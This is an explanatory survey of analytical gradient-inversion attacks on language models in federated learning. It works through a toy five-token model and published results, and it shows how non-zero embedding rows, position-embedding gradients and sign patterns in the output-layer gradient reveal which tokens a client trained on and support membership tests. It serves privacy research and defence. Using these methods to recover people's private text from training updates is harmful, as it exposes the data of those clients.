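# Analytical gradient-inversion attacks on language models

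## Federated training, tokens and what the observer sees

Gradient inversion recovers private training data from the gradients that machine-learning systems exchange during training. The problem arises mainly in federated learning, where clients such as phones or hospitals keep their data and send model updates to a server, which combines them into one shared model. These updates consist of numbers, but they can reveal the text a language model was trained on. Two of the model's matrices have one row for each word or word piece it knows, and training on a sentence affects the rows for that sentence's words in a recognisable way. Analytical attacks recover the words by inspecting those rows.

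### One round of federated learning

In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated learning with phones in mind. One of their motivating cases was the text people type on a mobile keyboard. This text is excellent training data for next-word prediction, but people have good reason not to upload it because it includes passwords and private messages.

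At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current model parameters $\theta_t$. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ training examples, computes a gradient $g_k$ on its own data. The gradient has one number per parameter, and that number gives how the loss (the model's error) changes as the parameter changes. The client sends $g_k$ back. The server averages the gradients, weighting each client by its number of examples, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

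$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and $n$ is the total number of examples across all clients in the round. The server then broadcasts $\theta_{t+1}$, and the next round begins.

McMahan and colleagues call this version FedSGD. It needs many rounds, and phones have slow connections, so their main proposal was FedAvg, in which each client takes many small steps locally before reporting. A client with 600 examples that goes over them 20 times in minibatches of 50 takes 240 steps per round. The client then sends either its changed model or just the change. In the pseudocode of *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's system, the client multiplies the change by a weight based on the size of its dataset and sends both the product and the weight, so anyone who reads the message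 can divide the weight out. "Update" can mean either a single gradient or the accumulated result of several steps. With plain gradient descent, the accumulated result is $-\eta$ times a sum of gradients, each taken at slightly different parameters.

Federated deployments come in two different sizes. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues put a typical phone deployment at 50 to 5,000 devices per round, out of a population of millions or billions, in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019). They expect each phone to take part in a given training task only once. Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's QuickType were early examples. A deployment among organisations has perhaps 2 to 100 clients, and the same ones can join every round, so an observer may see repeated updates from the same hospital. Federated fine-tuning of large language models tends towards this smaller kind. *Stealing Exact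 Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes parties with medical records, financial reports or legal documents who want a specialised model without pooling their files.

McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. The first claim is a theorem, but the second depends on the model. A footnote in the same paper describes an exception, in which the model's input is a sparse list of which words occur and the non-zero gradients reveal exactly which words the user typed. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) still described it as conventional wisdom that nobody could obtain the training data from gradients, and showed that this was wrong for small batches.

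### From a sentence to a gradient

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or word pieces. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, give "is" as a typical whole-word token and "ing" and "pre" as typical pieces. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of all its tokens. It has size $C$, and each token in it has an id number. A sentence becomes a sequence of ids, usually with special tokens added to mark its beginning and end.

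The model turns each id into a vector using the embedding matrix, a table with $C$ rows and $d$ columns. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes this as looking up the token's row or, equivalently, multiplying the matrix by a vector that is 1 at the token's id and 0 everywhere else. Many models also add a vector for the token's position at this stage, because later layers could not tell one word order from another without position information.

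Those layers, the transformer layers, mix information between positions. In models of the GPT family, position $t$ can draw only on tokens up to and including $t$. The result at each position is a hidden state $h_t$, a vector of length $d$ (the hidden dimension) that the model uses to predict what comes next. The output matrix $W$, also with $C$ rows and $d$ columns, turns the hidden state into one score per token: the score of token $j$ is the inner product of row $j$ with $h_t$. Papers call this matrix the projection layer, the decoder, the LM head or the unembedding. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

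$$p_t(j) = \frac{\exp(W_j \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} \exp(W_i \cdot h_t)}$$

Some models have tied embeddings, meaning they use one matrix as both the embedding matrix and the output matrix. Gupta, Gao and colleagues (2022) write their language model this way in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, calling the shared matrix $W$.

During training the correct next token is already in the text, so no labeling is needed. The loss at position $t$ is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_t(y_t)$, where $y_t$ is the token that actually follows. It is near zero when the model gives that token a probability near 1, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. A trained model generating text uses only the prediction at the last position, but the training loss adds up the losses at every position that has a next token, so a text of $n$ tokens yields $n-1$ predictions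 to learn from. Some models are trained differently. BERT learns to fill in masked tokens, and a classifier has an output matrix with one row per class instead of one per token.

The backward pass computes the gradient by automatic differentiation, which starts from the loss and works back through the output matrix, the transformer layers, and finally the embedding matrix, recording how the loss would respond to a change in each parameter. The gradient therefore has the same layout as the model, with a $C$ by $d$ block for the embedding matrix and, unless the embeddings are tied, a separate $C$ by $d$ block for the output matrix. In both blocks, row 17 belongs to token 17, and an observer with the vocabulary knows which word that is.

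### A vocabulary of five tokens

This example uses a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens (the, cat, dog, sat, ran), so $C = 5$, and a hidden dimension of $d = 3$. The client's private text is "the cat sat". The training targets are "cat" after "the" and "sat" after "the cat". Suppose the transformer layers produce the hidden state $h_1 = (1, 0, 1)$ after "the" and $h_2 = (0, 1, 1)$ after "the cat". All the numbers are illustrative.

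| Id | Token | Embedding row | Output row | Probability after "the" | Probability after "the cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | (0.2, 0.1, 0.5) | (−0.2, −0.2, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | cat | (0.7, 0.3, −0.1) | (1.0, −0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | dog | (0.6, 0.4, −0.2) | (1.0, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | sat | (−0.3, 0.8, 0.1) | (−0.4, 1.0, 0.4) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | ran | (−0.4, 0.7, 0.2) | (−0.1, 1.0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.3 |

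The score of "cat" after "the" is $1.0 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.4$. "Dog" scores 1.1 and the other tokens score 0. Softmax turns these scores into the probabilities in the fifth column (rounded to one decimal place). The model gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 both times, so the loss is about 0.9 for each prediction and about 1.8 for the whole text.

The token set of a batch is the distinct tokens in it, and the token counts are how often each one occurs. Papers use "bag of words" for either. For "the cat sat", the set is {the, cat, sat} and every count is 1. For "the cat sat the dog ran", the set would be the whole vocabulary, with a count of 2 for "the". Input tokens and target tokens also differ. In "the cat sat", the inputs are "the" and "cat" and the targets are "cat" and "sat", so "the" is never a target and "sat" is never an input. "Dog" and "ran" are in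 the vocabulary but not in this text, and an attack on the toy model succeeds if it can tell them from the other three tokens.

This literature often uses the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent directions among its rows. A matrix with rows $h_1$ and $h_2$ has rank 2. Adding a third row $(1, 1, 2)$ leaves the rank at 2, because that row is $h_1 + h_2$. With $d = 3$ columns, the rank can never exceed 3, however many tokens the client trains on.

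### Where an observer can stand

An honest-but-curious observer follows the training protocol and tries to learn private data from what it legitimately receives. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, contrast it with a malicious server, which alters the model's architecture or parameters to make clients leak more. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, point out that a participant who trains on a specially designed extra objective and submits the result still counts as honest-but-curious, because the cryptographic definition restricts the messages and not the inputs behind them. Analytical attacks on text need only a weaker adversary, one that reads what it receives.

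The server sees the most. Avent and colleagues describe an honest-but-curious server that can inspect every update from every client in every round. It also holds the parameters and the vocabulary, since it distributes the model. McMahan and colleagues suggested that clients could send updates without identifying metadata, over an anonymising network such as Tor. That would hide who sent an update but not its contents. Hiding individual updates from the server requires a further technique, such as secure aggregation.

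An eavesdropper on one client's link sees as much of that client as the server does, but less of the rest of the federation. Gupta and colleagues assume an eavesdropper who knows the vocabulary and can read, at any training step, the parameters sent to the client (embedding matrix included) and the gradient it returns. *MedHE* (2025), a design for federated learning in healthcare, gives compromised routers and surveillance at the internet provider as examples of such eavesdroppers. That design encrypts its traffic, though, and an eavesdropper needs a readable link to start any of these attacks. I would treat the eavesdropper mainly as a convenient model of someone who has one client's update, since a curious server already fits that description.

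Another client receives no one else's update, only the new model in each broadcast, but it can work backwards from that. Shrikanth and colleagues spell out the arithmetic for $c$ clients with equal weights. The observer saves two successive models and takes the difference, which gives the average gradient of all the clients. It then removes its own gradient $G_t^{\text{own}}$, which it knows:

$$G_t = \frac{\theta_t - \theta_{t+1}}{\eta}, \qquad R_t = \frac{c\,G_t - G_t^{\text{own}}}{c-1}$$

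The remainder $R_t$ is the average gradient of the other $c-1$ clients. With two clients, it is the other client's gradient. With more, it is a mixture, and Melis and colleagues note that the observer may then learn something about the data without being able to trace it to a particular participant. To compute $R_t$, the client must see both models, which a phone that joins a single round does not. The division by $\eta$ also assumes that the server takes a plain gradient step, but Gupta and colleagues note that language models are usually trained in practice with the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradient first.

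All three observers know the parameters, the vocabulary and some update, but not every attack uses all of these. For example, RLG, the attack in *Revealing and Protecting Labels in Distributed Training* (2021), uses the vocabulary, which matches ids to tokens, and the update to the final layer.

### Analytical attacks and gradient matching

Gradient matching recovers data by iterative search. In the version of Zhu and colleagues, the attacker starts from a random dummy input, computes the gradient it would produce, and repeatedly adjusts the input to shrink the squared distance between that gradient and the observed one. Because tokens are discrete, an attacker recovering text adjusts embedding vectors and replaces each with the nearest token at the end. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) also describes this procedure as standard for text.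 An analytical attack recovers the data directly from the structure of the gradient, or solves for it, without a dummy input. For example, if only certain rows of a matrix can be non-zero, the attacker lists those rows. Many attacks on text combine an analytical step with a search. FILM, the method of Gupta and colleagues, for example, first extracts a set of tokens and then uses the language model itself to arrange them into sentences.

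Surveys use the similar term "analytics-based" differently. Guo and colleagues reserve it for attacks in which a malicious server tampers with the model, and judge them impractical because clients can easily detect the tampering. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) excludes these attacks for much the same reason. The objection does not apply to language models, because their embedding and output matrices already have the structure that analytical attacks exploit, so a client that checks its model for modifications will find none.

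Researchers score a recovered token set by precision, the share of reported tokens that are right, and recall, the share of true tokens that the attack reports. An attack on the toy model that reported {the, cat, dog} would have a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/3. Reporting all five tokens would raise recall to 1 but lower precision to 3/5, so neither measure is very informative alone. Exact match, a stricter measure, is the share of token sets or whole sentences that the attack recovers without error. Gupta and colleagues argue that recovering even one sentence from a batch breaks the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide, since an observer who does this for every batch obtains a considerable part of the client's data.

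## Why only the tokens that were read get a non-zero embedding gradient

An observer who wants the token set of a batch can start with the embedding matrix, because training on a text changes only the rows the model looked up to read it. This follows from the chain rule alone, so it holds for any layers after the lookup and at any stage of training.

Let $E$ be the embedding matrix, $E_v$ the row of token $v$, and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the ids of the tokens in the text. At position $i$ the model copies out row $s_i$, which gives the vector $e_i = E_{s_i}$. If the model has a separate output matrix, $E$ can affect the loss $\mathcal{L}$ only through these copies. Nudging row $v$ moves every copy of that row by the same amount and leaves all the other vectors alone, so the total effect on the loss is the sum of the effects at the positions that hold token $v$:

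$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial E_v} = \sum_{i\,:\,s_i = v} \delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i}$$

The position gradient $\delta_i$, a vector of length $d$, measures how the loss responds to a change in the vector at position $i$. For a token that does not occur in the text, the sum over its positions has no terms, so its gradient row is exactly zero. For example, changing the embedding of "dog" cannot affect the loss on a text without "dog". The observer can therefore list the non-zero rows without choosing a threshold.

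Conversely, a token that the model did read gets a non-zero row unless its position gradients cancel in all $d$ coordinates, which does not happen in practice with hundreds of coordinates. Shrikanth and colleagues point out that the method is not limited by the number of tokens or the hidden dimension. Rank-based tests are limited in this way because the rank cannot exceed $d$.

Melis and colleagues were the first to describe the leak for embedding matrices, in 2018, for both text and lists of visited places. McMahan and colleagues had earlier warned in a footnote of a similar leak in a model that takes a list of words as input. Zhu and colleagues called the leak "shallow" because it reveals the words without their order, and many sentences can fit the same set of words.

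### The toy gradient

With the text "the cat sat", the toy model reads "the" at position 1 and "cat" at position 2. Suppose the backward pass gives $\delta_1 = (0.2, -0.1, 0)$ and $\delta_2 = (-0.3, 0.4, 0.1)$. The vector $\delta_1$ combines effects on both predictions, because the transformer layers carry information about "the" forward to position 2, while $\delta_2$ reflects only the second prediction. The embedding block of the gradient is then

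$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial E} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.1 & 0 \\ -0.3 & 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{matrix} \text{the} \\ \text{cat} \\ \text{dog} \\ \text{sat} \\ \text{ran} \end{matrix}$$

The observer reports {the, cat}. Precision is 1 and recall is 2/3, because "sat" is missing.

The gradient also doesn't directly give the number of times each token occurs. If the text were "the cat sat the dog ran", the row for "the" would be $\delta_1 + \delta_4$, a single vector that doesn't show it is a sum. Gupta and colleagues note that the size of a row can be used to estimate how often its token occurs. The estimate is rough, since one occurrence where the model predicted badly can contribute more than two ordinary ones.

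### Position embeddings and the length of the longest text

Some models, such as GPT-2, also learn a table $P$ with one row per position and add row $i$ to the token's vector, so that $e_i = E_{s_i} + P_i$. By the same argument as for tokens, row $i$ of the gradient for $P$ is the sum of $\delta_i$ over all the texts in the batch that reach position $i$, and it is zero if none does. In the toy case rows 1 and 2 are non-zero and row 3 is zero, so the longest text had two positions that fed a prediction, and therefore three tokens. If the batch also held the two-token text "dog ran", that text would add only to row 1, and the last non-zero row would still be row 2.

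Gupta and colleagues find the length of the longest sentence in a batch this way. Software usually pads shorter texts to a common length with a filler token, which adds nothing to either table's gradient as long as the client leaves it out of the attention and the loss. If the client counted the filler in the loss, the method would give the padded length instead.

*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) reports that Lu and colleagues used their attack APRIL to show that position-embedding gradients can reveal the full sequence, not just its length, when the batch holds one text. One possible way to do this is to match rows of the position gradient to rows of the token gradient. With one text, row $i$ of the position gradient is exactly $\delta_i$. In the toy example, row 1 is $(0.2, -0.1, 0)$, which is also the row for "the", and row 2 matches the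 row for "cat", so the order is "the", then "cat". A repeated token's row is the sum of several position rows, and the observer has to find which ones. With more texts in the batch, every position row becomes a mixture, so this matching no longer works.

Many newer models have no table of learned position embeddings. Pythia and the LLaMA models use rotary embeddings, which encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention layers. Their embedding gradient therefore gives the token set but not the length.

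### The last token of a text

"Sat" is missing from the toy result because the model predicts it but never uses it to predict anything. Many implementations do look up the last token's embedding, because it is simpler to feed in the whole text and discard the final output. But the gradient at that position is still zero, because no loss is computed there and earlier positions in a GPT-style model cannot attend to it. The token is lost only if it occurs nowhere else in the batch as an input. For example, a full stop in the middle of one text gives the full stop's row a non-zero gradient, even if every other full stop in the batch is at the end of a text.

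*DAGER* (2024), which recovers text from the gradients of attention layers, independently confirms this. Its reconstructions under next-token prediction scored above 99 out of 100 but fell short of 100 because the last token of each text is used only as a target.

Shrikanth and colleagues published a measurement of this gap in November 2026. They used Pythia-160M, a small open model with separate embedding and output matrices. The observer was a client holding the averaged gradient of four other clients, each of which had trained on 32 movie-review texts of up to 16 tokens. The reference set for those 128 texts had 921 tokens. The non-zero rows gave 866 of them and no others, for a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.94. The batch could hold up to 2,048 tokens, well over the model's hidden dimension of 768, but this did not harm recovery.

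The rule explains the 55 missing tokens. A token is missing if it occurs only in final positions, and 128 texts have 128 of those. The 16-token cap also cuts many reviews off mid-sentence, so they end on a word, perhaps a rare one, instead of a full stop. To allow for such words when they rebuild sentences, Shrikanth and colleagues also let a sentence end on any of the 256 tokens outside the set that have the largest rows in the gradient of the output matrix.

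The training objective determines which tokens are missing from the set. BERT replaces a masked word with a special mask token, so the masked word's row stays zero unless the word also occurs unmasked in the batch. If a classifier's prediction depends on the whole text, no token is only a target, so every token in the text has a non-zero row.

### Several steps and several clients

For a client that takes $T$ local steps before reporting, *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) writes the observed change as

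$$\theta_0 - \theta_T = \eta \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_\tau)$$

The observer knows $\theta_0$ and $\theta_T$ but none of the parameters in between. Gradient matching suffers because a dummy gradient computed at $\theta_0$ no longer fits the observed sum, and the mismatch grows with $T$. The zero pattern is unaffected, because the row of an absent token is zero at any parameters and therefore in every term of the sum. If the client trains first on "the cat sat" and then on "the dog ran", the rows for "the", "cat" and "dog" change, while those for "sat" and "ran" do not.

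The update therefore shows the set of all tokens that the model read during the local steps. Starting from this set, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered the same number of whole sentences in each of 20 configurations of local step count and learning rate. Attacks on other layers are less robust. For example, *DAGER*'s score for recovered words, on GPT-2 with ten local passes over 16 texts, fell from 99.8 to 84.2 when the learning rate rose tenfold.

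An observer who receives an updated model instead of a gradient has to subtract the old parameters from the new ones, and both are rounded. This works well with 32-bit parameters. But if the client stores its parameters in a 16-bit format and uses a small learning rate, an update can be too small to change the stored values, so a row that should have changed appears unchanged. These errors reduce recall but not precision.

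Averaging over clients works like averaging over steps. A row in the average is zero only if it is zero for every client. Accordingly, Melis and colleagues found that the embedding gradient leaks the combined words of all the honest participants. This combined set becomes less informative as it grows. In a phone deployment with thousands of devices per round, nearly every common token will appear in somebody's text, so an observer learns only from the presence of rare tokens or the absence of fairly common ones. A server that sees each update separately avoids this problem.

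### Adam and weight decay

For each parameter, the Adam optimiser keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient (the momentum) and a running average $v$ of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Adam then moves the parameter by $-\eta\, \hat m_t / (\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon)$. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a row has had zero gradient at every step so far, $m$ is zero and the row does not move. On the first step, every parameter with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by almost exactly $\eta$, whatever the gradient's size.

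The table shows how much each row of the toy embedding matrix changes in one step with a learning rate of 0.1. The last column includes weight decay, a common way to reduce overfitting, which here shrinks every parameter by 1% at each step.

| Token | Plain step | First Adam step | Plain step with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (−0.02, 0.01, 0) | (−0.1, 0.1, 0) | (−0.022, 0.009, −0.005) |
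| cat | (0.03, −0.04, −0.01) | (0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | (0.023, −0.043, −0.009) |
| dog | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.006, −0.004, 0.002) |
| sat | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.003, −0.008, −0.001) |
| ran | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.004, −0.007, −0.002) |

Adam destroys most of the information about the relative sizes of gradient entries but keeps the zeros. When Shrikanth and colleagues let the server apply Adam to the averaged gradient in the first round, their exact recoveries fell from 100 sentences out of 128 to none, because the rest of their method relies on the sizes. A client watching the broadcasts also can't subtract its own gradient, because the server has rescaled the averaged gradient as a whole. But the client knows its own tokens, so any other embedding row that changed corresponds to a token another client read.

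Once Adam has a history, a non-zero update to an embedding row no longer shows that its token was in the current batch. If an earlier batch contained "dog", the row for "dog" still has some momentum and keeps changing even when later batches don't contain the word. TensorFlow's notes on its Adam code describe this behavior for rows that the current batch does not use. With the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$, about a third of the momentum is left after ten steps, and it never reaches exactly zero. Variants such as TensorFlow's LazyAdam and PyTorch's SparseAdam update the running averages only for rows that appear in the current gradient, which reduces computation and, as a side effect, leaves the rows of absent tokens unchanged.

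How much the optimiser's history matters depends on who runs it. If a client starts Adam afresh each round, the only rows that move are those of tokens it read in that round. If a server runs Adam across rounds, momentum may move the row of a token read weeks ago. An observer that has followed the run from the start can still compute how far momentum alone would move each row, and look for rows that moved differently.

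Weight decay is easier to undo. In the last column of the table, the rows for "dog", "sat" and "ran" each shrink by exactly 1%. After $T$ steps at the same settings, every untouched row equals its old value times $0.99^T$. The observer has the old values, so it divides new by old and gets the same ratio in every coordinate of every untouched row. It does not need to know the decay setting, because most of the vocabulary is absent from any one batch, so the most common ratio is the one produced by decay alone.

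Other conditions do defeat this simple form of the method. In a model with tied embeddings, the output layer contributes to the gradient of nearly every row, and adding noise to the gradient has a similar effect. A client that does not train the embedding matrix sends no gradient for it.

### Testing for a particular text

Melis and colleagues used the token set to infer membership, testing whether a given text, or a given person's list of places, occurred in someone else's training data. In each training step, the observer, who was another participant, subtracted their own contribution from the update and listed the non-zero rows, which gave the set $V_t$ of words in the other party's batch. To test a record with word set $V_r$, the observer checked whether any of the sets $V_1, \dots, V_T$ contained $V_r$.

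They ran the test on two datasets. For each, they split the data evenly between the observer and one target, who trained the model jointly for 3,000 steps. The first dataset covered 15,548 New York City users of FourSquare, an app in which people check in at places they visit. The model learned to predict a user's gender from those places, with a vocabulary of the 30,000 most popular ones. The second contained 17,938 Yelp reviews of medical specialists. The model learned to predict a review's score, with a vocabulary of the 5,000 most frequent words.

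| Records per batch | Precision on Yelp | Precision on FourSquare |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.92 | – |
| 64 | 0.84 | – |
| 100 | – | 0.99 |
| 128 | 0.75 | – |
| 200 | – | 0.98 |
| 256 | 0.66 | – |
| 500 | – | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.62 | – |
| 1,000 | – | 0.76 |
| 2,000 | – | 0.62 |

Recall was 1 throughout, because the tokens of a record in the data are always contained in the token set of its own batch. In a next-token model, the observer would first have to leave out the record's last token. All the errors were false alarms, which become more common as the batch grows because a larger set contains more records by chance. At the largest batch size tried on each dataset, 38% of the alarms were false.

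The test stayed precise at much larger batch sizes on FourSquare, probably because a combination of particular places is rarer than a combination of common English words. With local training, a client that trains on 600 reviews before reporting reveals one set of tokens for all 600. To the observer this is equivalent to a batch size of 600, at which precision on Yelp had fallen to about 0.6.

Melis and colleagues tested whether allowing only common words protects users. They measured how well the classifiers still worked by AUC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cutting the FourSquare vocabulary from 30,000 places to 3,000 lowered the attack's precision from 0.91 to 0.65, but it also lowered the gender classifier's AUC from 0.64 to 0.51, which made the model useless. On a corpus of student reviews, cutting the vocabulary from 4,000 words to 500 lowered the classifier's AUC only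 from 0.91 to 0.84, but the attack's precision was still 0.82.

An observer can also learn from the token set without looking for a particular record. Melis and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the token sets of Yelp batches to tell which kind of doctor the reviews were about, and it was almost always right. Words such as "knee" and "shoulder" indicated orthopaedists, for example. A similar classifier identified the author of reviews with an AUC above 0.95 even when that author had written only 30% of the batch. For some authors it still worked well with 30 participants, which they attribute to unusual combinations of words. Suliman and Leith (2022), who studied the model behind Google's Gboard keyboard in *Two Models are Better than One*, add that a set of words is enough for surveillance by keyword blacklist, even without the word order.

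## What the signs in the final-layer gradient say about the predicted tokens

The toy model's embedding gradient leaves out "sat", but the gradient of the output matrix contains information about it. At each position, training raises the score of the token that came next in the text and lowers the scores of all the others, so the score gradients have opposite signs in the two cases. Here, a "predicted token" is the token that actually came next, even if the model's best guess was different.

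### The gradient of one prediction

Write $z_t(j) = W_j \cdot h_t$ for the score of token $j$ at position $t$. The loss at that position is

$$\ell_t = -\log p_t(y_t) = -z_t(y_t) + \log \sum_{i=1}^{C} \exp(z_t(i))$$

Differentiating the first term with respect to $z_t(j)$ gives $-1$ if $j$ is the true next token $y_t$ and 0 otherwise. Differentiating the second gives the softmax probability $p_t(j)$. Together they form the score gradient:

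$$g_t(j) = \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial z_t(j)} = p_t(j) - \mathbf{1}[j = y_t]$$

Softmax probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the entry for the true token lies between −1 and 0 and every other entry lies between 0 and 1. Exactly one entry is therefore negative. In the toy model, the probabilities after "the" were (0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and the true token was "cat". Subtracting 1 from the probability of "cat" gives $g_1 = (0.1, -0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1)$. After "the cat", where the true token was "sat", the same subtraction gives $g_2 = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, -0.6, 0.3)$.

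A client sends gradients for parameters and not for scores, so the observer never receives $g_1$ or $g_2$. The chain rule multiplies each entry by the hidden state that produced the score and adds up the positions:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_j} = \sum_t g_t(j)\, h_t$$

The row for "cat" is $-0.6 \times (1, 0, 1) + 0.1 \times (0, 1, 1) = (-0.6, 0.1, -0.5)$. The token "ran" is not in the text, and its row is $(0.1, 0.3, 0.4)$. Every row is non-zero because the model gives every token some probability, so the observer can't rule out tokens by looking for zero rows, as in the embedding matrix, and has to use the signs instead.

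The signs are reliable only if the training target puts all its weight on one token. *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) points out that label smoothing and mixup, two common training tricks, can make the true label's entry positive. Label smoothing spreads a little of the true token's target weight over all the tokens. With a smoothing weight of 0.1, the toy targets would be 0.92 for the true token and 0.02 for each of the others. If the model gave "cat" a probability of 0.95, the entry for "cat" would be +0.03. An absent token with a probability below 0.02 would wrongly get a negative entry. In a vocabulary of 50,000 the threshold would be 0.000002, and a trained model gives many tokens a lower probability.

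### Reading one label from one example

Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, used the sign to read the label of a single training image. With only one prediction, row $j$ of the gradient is $g(j)\,h$, so the inner product of two rows is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_i} \cdot \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_j} = g(i)\, g(j)\, \lVert h \rVert^2$$

The squared length of $h$ is positive, so the sign of the dot product of two rows depends only on their score gradients. The true label's row has a negative dot product with every other row, while any two other rows have a positive one. If the toy text were just "the cat", the rows for "cat" and "dog" would be $(-0.6, 0, -0.6)$ and $(0.3, 0, 0.3)$, with a dot product of −0.36. The dot product of the rows for "the" and "dog" would be +0.06.

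This works for any architecture below the output layer, at any stage of training, and whatever the signs in $h$. Zhao and colleagues tested it 1,000 times on each of three image datasets with between 10 and 5,749 classes, using randomly initialised networks, and it recovered the label every time. Gradient matching, which estimates the image and the label together, recovered the correct label in 90% of cases on the easiest dataset and 79% on the hardest.

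The product rule needs at least three classes, because with two the rows are exact opposites and their product is negative whichever label is right. This matters when a client fine-tunes a language model to give yes-or-no answers. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) handles that case by also relating the gradient to the hidden representations, and it compares each label's contributions summed over the batch.

The more serious limit is that the gradient has to come from one example, which for a language model means one prediction. A three-token text already has two predictions. In the toy gradient for "the cat sat", the rows for "cat" and "sat" have a product of +0.13, so neither token passes the test, and no other token does.

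### Batches and the sign of the hidden state

*See through Gradients* (Yin, Mallya and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to batches in order to reconstruct photographs. Its networks apply a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, before the output layer. If no hidden coordinate is negative, the row of a label that is absent from the batch is a sum of non-negative terms, so a negative entry in a row means that its label was present.

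The converse doesn't hold, because positive contributions from other examples can cancel the negative one. Yin and colleagues first considered extending the method of Zhao and colleagues to batches by adding up each row and looking for a negative total, but they found it better to take the smallest entry in each row. To see the difference, suppose the model in the toy example had instead given "cat" a probability of 0.9 where it was the true token and 0.3 at the next position, where it was not. The row for "cat" would then be $-0.1 \times (1, 0, 1) + 0.3 \times (0, 1, 1) = (-0.1, 0.3, 0.2)$. The total is positive, but the first coordinate is still negative, because only the first hidden state is non-zero there.

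One method ranks the labels by the smallest entry in each label's row of the gradient and takes the $K$ lowest, where $K$ is the batch size. On batches of 96 ImageNet training photographs, it recovered 97.9% of the labels, compared with 80.5% when using row totals. On batches of 8, the figures were 99.6% and 95.9%. None of these batches contained the same label twice, which is a fair assumption for a few dozen photographs from 1,000 classes but not for text, where commas and common words recur often. *Revealing and Protecting Labels in Distributed Training* uses a variant that doesn't need $K$ and returns every label whose row has a negative entry.

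Both versions depend on non-negative hidden states. Suppose we flip the signs of the second hidden coordinate in the toy model and the second column of the output matrix. All the scores and probabilities stay the same, but $h_2$ becomes $(0, -1, 1)$.

| Token | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | Row with $h_2 = (0, 1, 1)$ | Row with $h_2 = (0, -1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.2) |
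| cat | −0.6 | 0.1 | (−0.6, 0.1, −0.5) | (−0.6, −0.1, −0.5) |
| dog | 0.3 | 0.1 | (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.3, −0.1, 0.4) |
| sat | 0.1 | −0.6 | (0.1, −0.6, −0.5) | (0.1, 0.6, −0.5) |
| ran | 0.1 | 0.3 | (0.1, 0.3, 0.4) | (0.1, −0.3, 0.4) |

In the fourth column, only "cat" and "sat" have negative entries, so an observer correctly identifies them as the predicted tokens. In the last column, every row has a negative entry, so the observer would also report "the", "dog" and "ran", which were not predicted tokens, and precision would fall from 1 to 2/5.

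*Revealing and Protecting Labels in Distributed Training* tests this directly on two image networks with 1,000 classes. On ResNet50, which uses ReLU, the rule made no false reports at any batch size, though recall fell from 0.996 with 10 images to 0.960 with 100. EfficientNetB0 uses the swish function, which can return negative values. Recall there was 1, but precision was 0.010 with 10 images, 0.049 with 50 and 0.095 with 100. The batches held about 10, 49 and 93 distinct labels on average, so reporting all 1,000 classes without looking at the gradient would give roughly the same precision.

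As in EfficientNet, the coordinates of a transformer's final hidden state, which usually comes from a normalisation layer, take both signs. The gradient row of an absent token is a sum of hidden states with positive weights. In a model such as GPT-2, at least one of the row's 768 coordinates is practically certain to be negative, so the rule would return the whole vocabulary.

### Which text came before a token

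The hidden states that spoil the sign rule are also useful to an observer, because they depend on the text that came before. Shrikanth and colleagues rewrite the row of token $j$, with its sign reversed, as a difference of two sums:

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_j} = \sum_{t\,:\,y_t = j} h_t \;-\; \sum_t p_t(j)\, h_t$$

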